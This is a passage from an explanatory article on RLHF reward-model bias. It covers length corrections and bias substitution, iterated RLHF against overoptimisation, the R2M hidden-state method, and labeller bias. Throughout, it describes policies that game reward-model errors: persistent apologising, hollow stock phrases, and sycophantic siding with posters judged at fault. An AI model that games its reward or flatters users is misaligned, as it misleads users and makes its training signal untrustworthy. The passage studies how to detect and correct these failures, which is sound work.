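If $a$ equals $\beta$ and every feature has a variance of 1, average length falls by one standard deviation. What happens to confidence and accuracy depends on how they vary with length in the reference model's responses:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
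|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The reward for confidence is the same in every row. Confidence rises in the middle two rows because the reward for length had kept confidence low by favouring long, hedged answers.

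### Why a fixed test cannot detect the substitution

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if it gives no additional information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the other tracked features are known. A correction reduces the reward model's dependence on one spurious feature, as measured on a fixed set of test responses. The correction counts as bias substitution if the optimal policy's true reward does not rise and the average of some other spurious feature changes.

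The direction of the change doesn't matter under this definition. A length correction that improved the answers and also reduced flattery would count as a "contaminated" success, although most developers would welcome both effects.

Their main theorem generalizes the table above. It constructs four reference models that lead to the four outcomes even though the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test responses are the same. No score computed from those responses can distinguish the outcomes, even if it uses the true reward, because the difference lies in the responses each policy produces.

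By a second theorem, developers can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and the comparison requires the true reward and a complete list of spurious features. In practice, developers can use a separate judge in place of the true reward and a limited list of features, but they can then rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

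The researchers also retested a length correction by Zeyu Huang and others (2025) on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but this pooled correlation hid the length preferences that remained. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

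Correcting a reward model's length bias could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Rewarding shorter responses might therefore favour sycophancy, although their length-penalty experiment found no significant change in it.

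Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward model biases. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported a measured improvement in the trained policy, but not how a stated set of other spurious features changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with best-of-n or a short PPO run on at least two reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy every time.

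They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores, because a correction can change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. In the regression example, deleting the length term shrinks the standard deviation of the scores by about a fifth. With the same $\beta$, this strengthens the penalty relative to the reward by about a quarter, so the smaller spread alone would make the policy change less, apart from any effect of no longer scoring length.

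If quality falls, developers can try removing only part of the reward for length. If a smaller correction improves quality, the original one was too large. If no partial correction helps, length probably carried useful information that the reward model could not detect otherwise.

### Retraining on the current policy's responses

To correct the reward model's treatment of one feature, developers must know what is wrong. Iterated RLHF avoids this requirement by repeating the whole training cycle. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and labellers choose between them. Developers use these choices to train a new reward model, then optimise a policy against it. The new labels provide direct evidence about the responses PPO now produces, whereas importance weighting reuses old labels.

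In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this cycle with PPO. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. They used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) and repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

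After the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When the policy restarted from the reference model in each round, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergences, including when the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs. The first reward model also trained on 1,000 pairs, so the improvement must have come from which responses were labeled rather than the number of labels.

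Combining the pairs from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, because the combined set had 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. Drawing a fixed number of pairs from all the rounds worked only slightly better than using the latest pairs.

Old pairs have another benefit when the reward model is misspecified. In the earlier example where quality depended only on length, the true reward peaked at an average length of 2, but the reward model could learn only a straight line. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and each round restarts from the reference model. The optimal policy's average length is then four times the slope of the line:

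| Round | Average length, latest pairs only | Average length, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −20 | 1.3 |

Lengths are measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. The first policy's responses are too long, so a line fitted only to them rewards shorter responses everywhere. The restarted policy then writes responses that are far too short, and the next line overcorrects in the other direction. Fitting one line to all the pairs averages the slopes, and the policy settles near the best length. Neural reward models can learn curves, so real training should swing much less. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training on the latest pairs still improved on the first round.

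They also tried combining the reward models themselves. With small reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters worked no better than using the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest score worked considerably better and came close to the results from combining all the data.

Results also depended on the starting policy. Restarting from the reference model was the most reliable option, although it discarded whatever the previous policy had learned. Policies trained from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those of its own starting point led to steady improvement, but did not correct the runs that had overoptimised most.

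Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed by then, which left less to correct. But each new policy still produced responses unlike those used to train its reward model, and at high divergences the proxy and gold reward distributions separated again.

### How the needed comparisons disappear

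A policy that has exploited an error in the reward model may no longer produce the responses that would reveal the error. For example, if the reward model overvalues a phrase, labellers can show that the phrase is worthless only by comparing responses with and without it. If a share $p$ of responses contains the phrase, the probability that exactly one response in a random pair contains it is $2p(1-p)$.

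In the earlier example, "I hope this helps" appeared in 2% of the reference model's responses, and a reward of 0.5 points raised this to 99.8% when $\beta$ was 0.05. About 39 of 1,000 response pairs from the reference model would differ in whether they contained the phrase, compared with only about four of 1,000 from the new policy. With about four such pairs, the standard error of the phrase's estimated reward is about 1 point, twice the size of the original error.

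Correcting the reward might not change the policy quickly either, because PPO can reinforce only responses that it samples. In a batch of 32, there is only about a 6% chance that at least one response lacks the phrase. Wolf and colleagues likewise blame reduced variety for the failure to recover when training continued from the latest policy.

Keeping old comparison pairs retains some of the contrasts that new pairs lack. Developers can also add responses from other models, or rewrite current responses without the suspected feature. Restarting the policy from the reference model brings back responses the current policy no longer produces, but this helps less if the habit has entered the reference model's training data, as happened with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

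If developers use the reward model's own scores to label its training data, training reinforces the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly rewards apologies. It scores the apologetic response in a pair higher, the developer labels that response "preferred", and training on that label widens the gap between the two scores. Labeling new responses this way adds no information about what people want.

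### Adding the policy's internal state

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that collapsed because of this kind of error. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy came to apologise persistently, which raised its reward.

R2M, a proposed remedy, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers a language model computes while processing text. These change as the policy changes, even for the same text. In a small test, hidden states from responses that exploited the reward model were more similar to one another than to those from normal responses.

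R2M adds a component that selects relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the text. After each policy update, it retrains this component and the final scoring layer, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole reward model. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

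Huang and colleagues tested R2M with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, but not with PPO. The table shows win rates with RLOO. The chat win rates, adjusted for length, are for Llama-3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, and the summary win rates are for Pythia 2.8B on Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained scoring layer only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
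| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise reduced the chat win rate to 25.4%. Without the hidden states, retraining the scoring layer on its own choices made the summaries worse, which a self-confirming loop could explain.

But part of the gain may have come from stronger optimisation. When the researchers dropped the preference term and trained only to widen score differences, the chat win rate was still 31.5%, which preserved about half of R2M's improvement over the fixed reward model. With a KL penalty, wider score differences have much the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, and R2M's policies did move further from the reference model.

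The apology example shows the problem but doesn't test the remedy. Hidden states might help a reward model recognise repetitive apologies, but R2M would still label those apologies as preferred in its training data if they had the highest scores. Other evidence would have to show that they were unwanted.

### Biases in the labels themselves

Iterated RLHF can correct the reward model's errors of generalisation, but not the labellers' own biases. If labellers consistently prefer answers that flatter them, each round would reproduce this preference more accurately, because the same people supply the new labels. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this limit, since the same gold model labelled the responses and measured the result. R2M collects no new human judgements, so it too can at best improve generalisation.

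Directly removing a feature's influence on the reward can counter a labelling bias, because the correction doesn't depend on why the reward model favours the feature. For example, a separate length output or a length penalty counters both labellers' taste for long answers and a misleading correlation between length and quality. Either method also removes any legitimate reward for useful detail, so someone has to decide how much of the preference for length is mistaken.

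Mismatched pairs can weaken the reward model's general preference for length or formatting, because a rule assigns their labels. They would leave the reward for flattery largely intact, since flattery depends on the prompt. Patterning can reduce the weight of pairs where labellers chose style over substance, as long as the benchmark's answers don't have the same bias. It is easier to check for this bias in answers about maths or code than in advice or emotional support.
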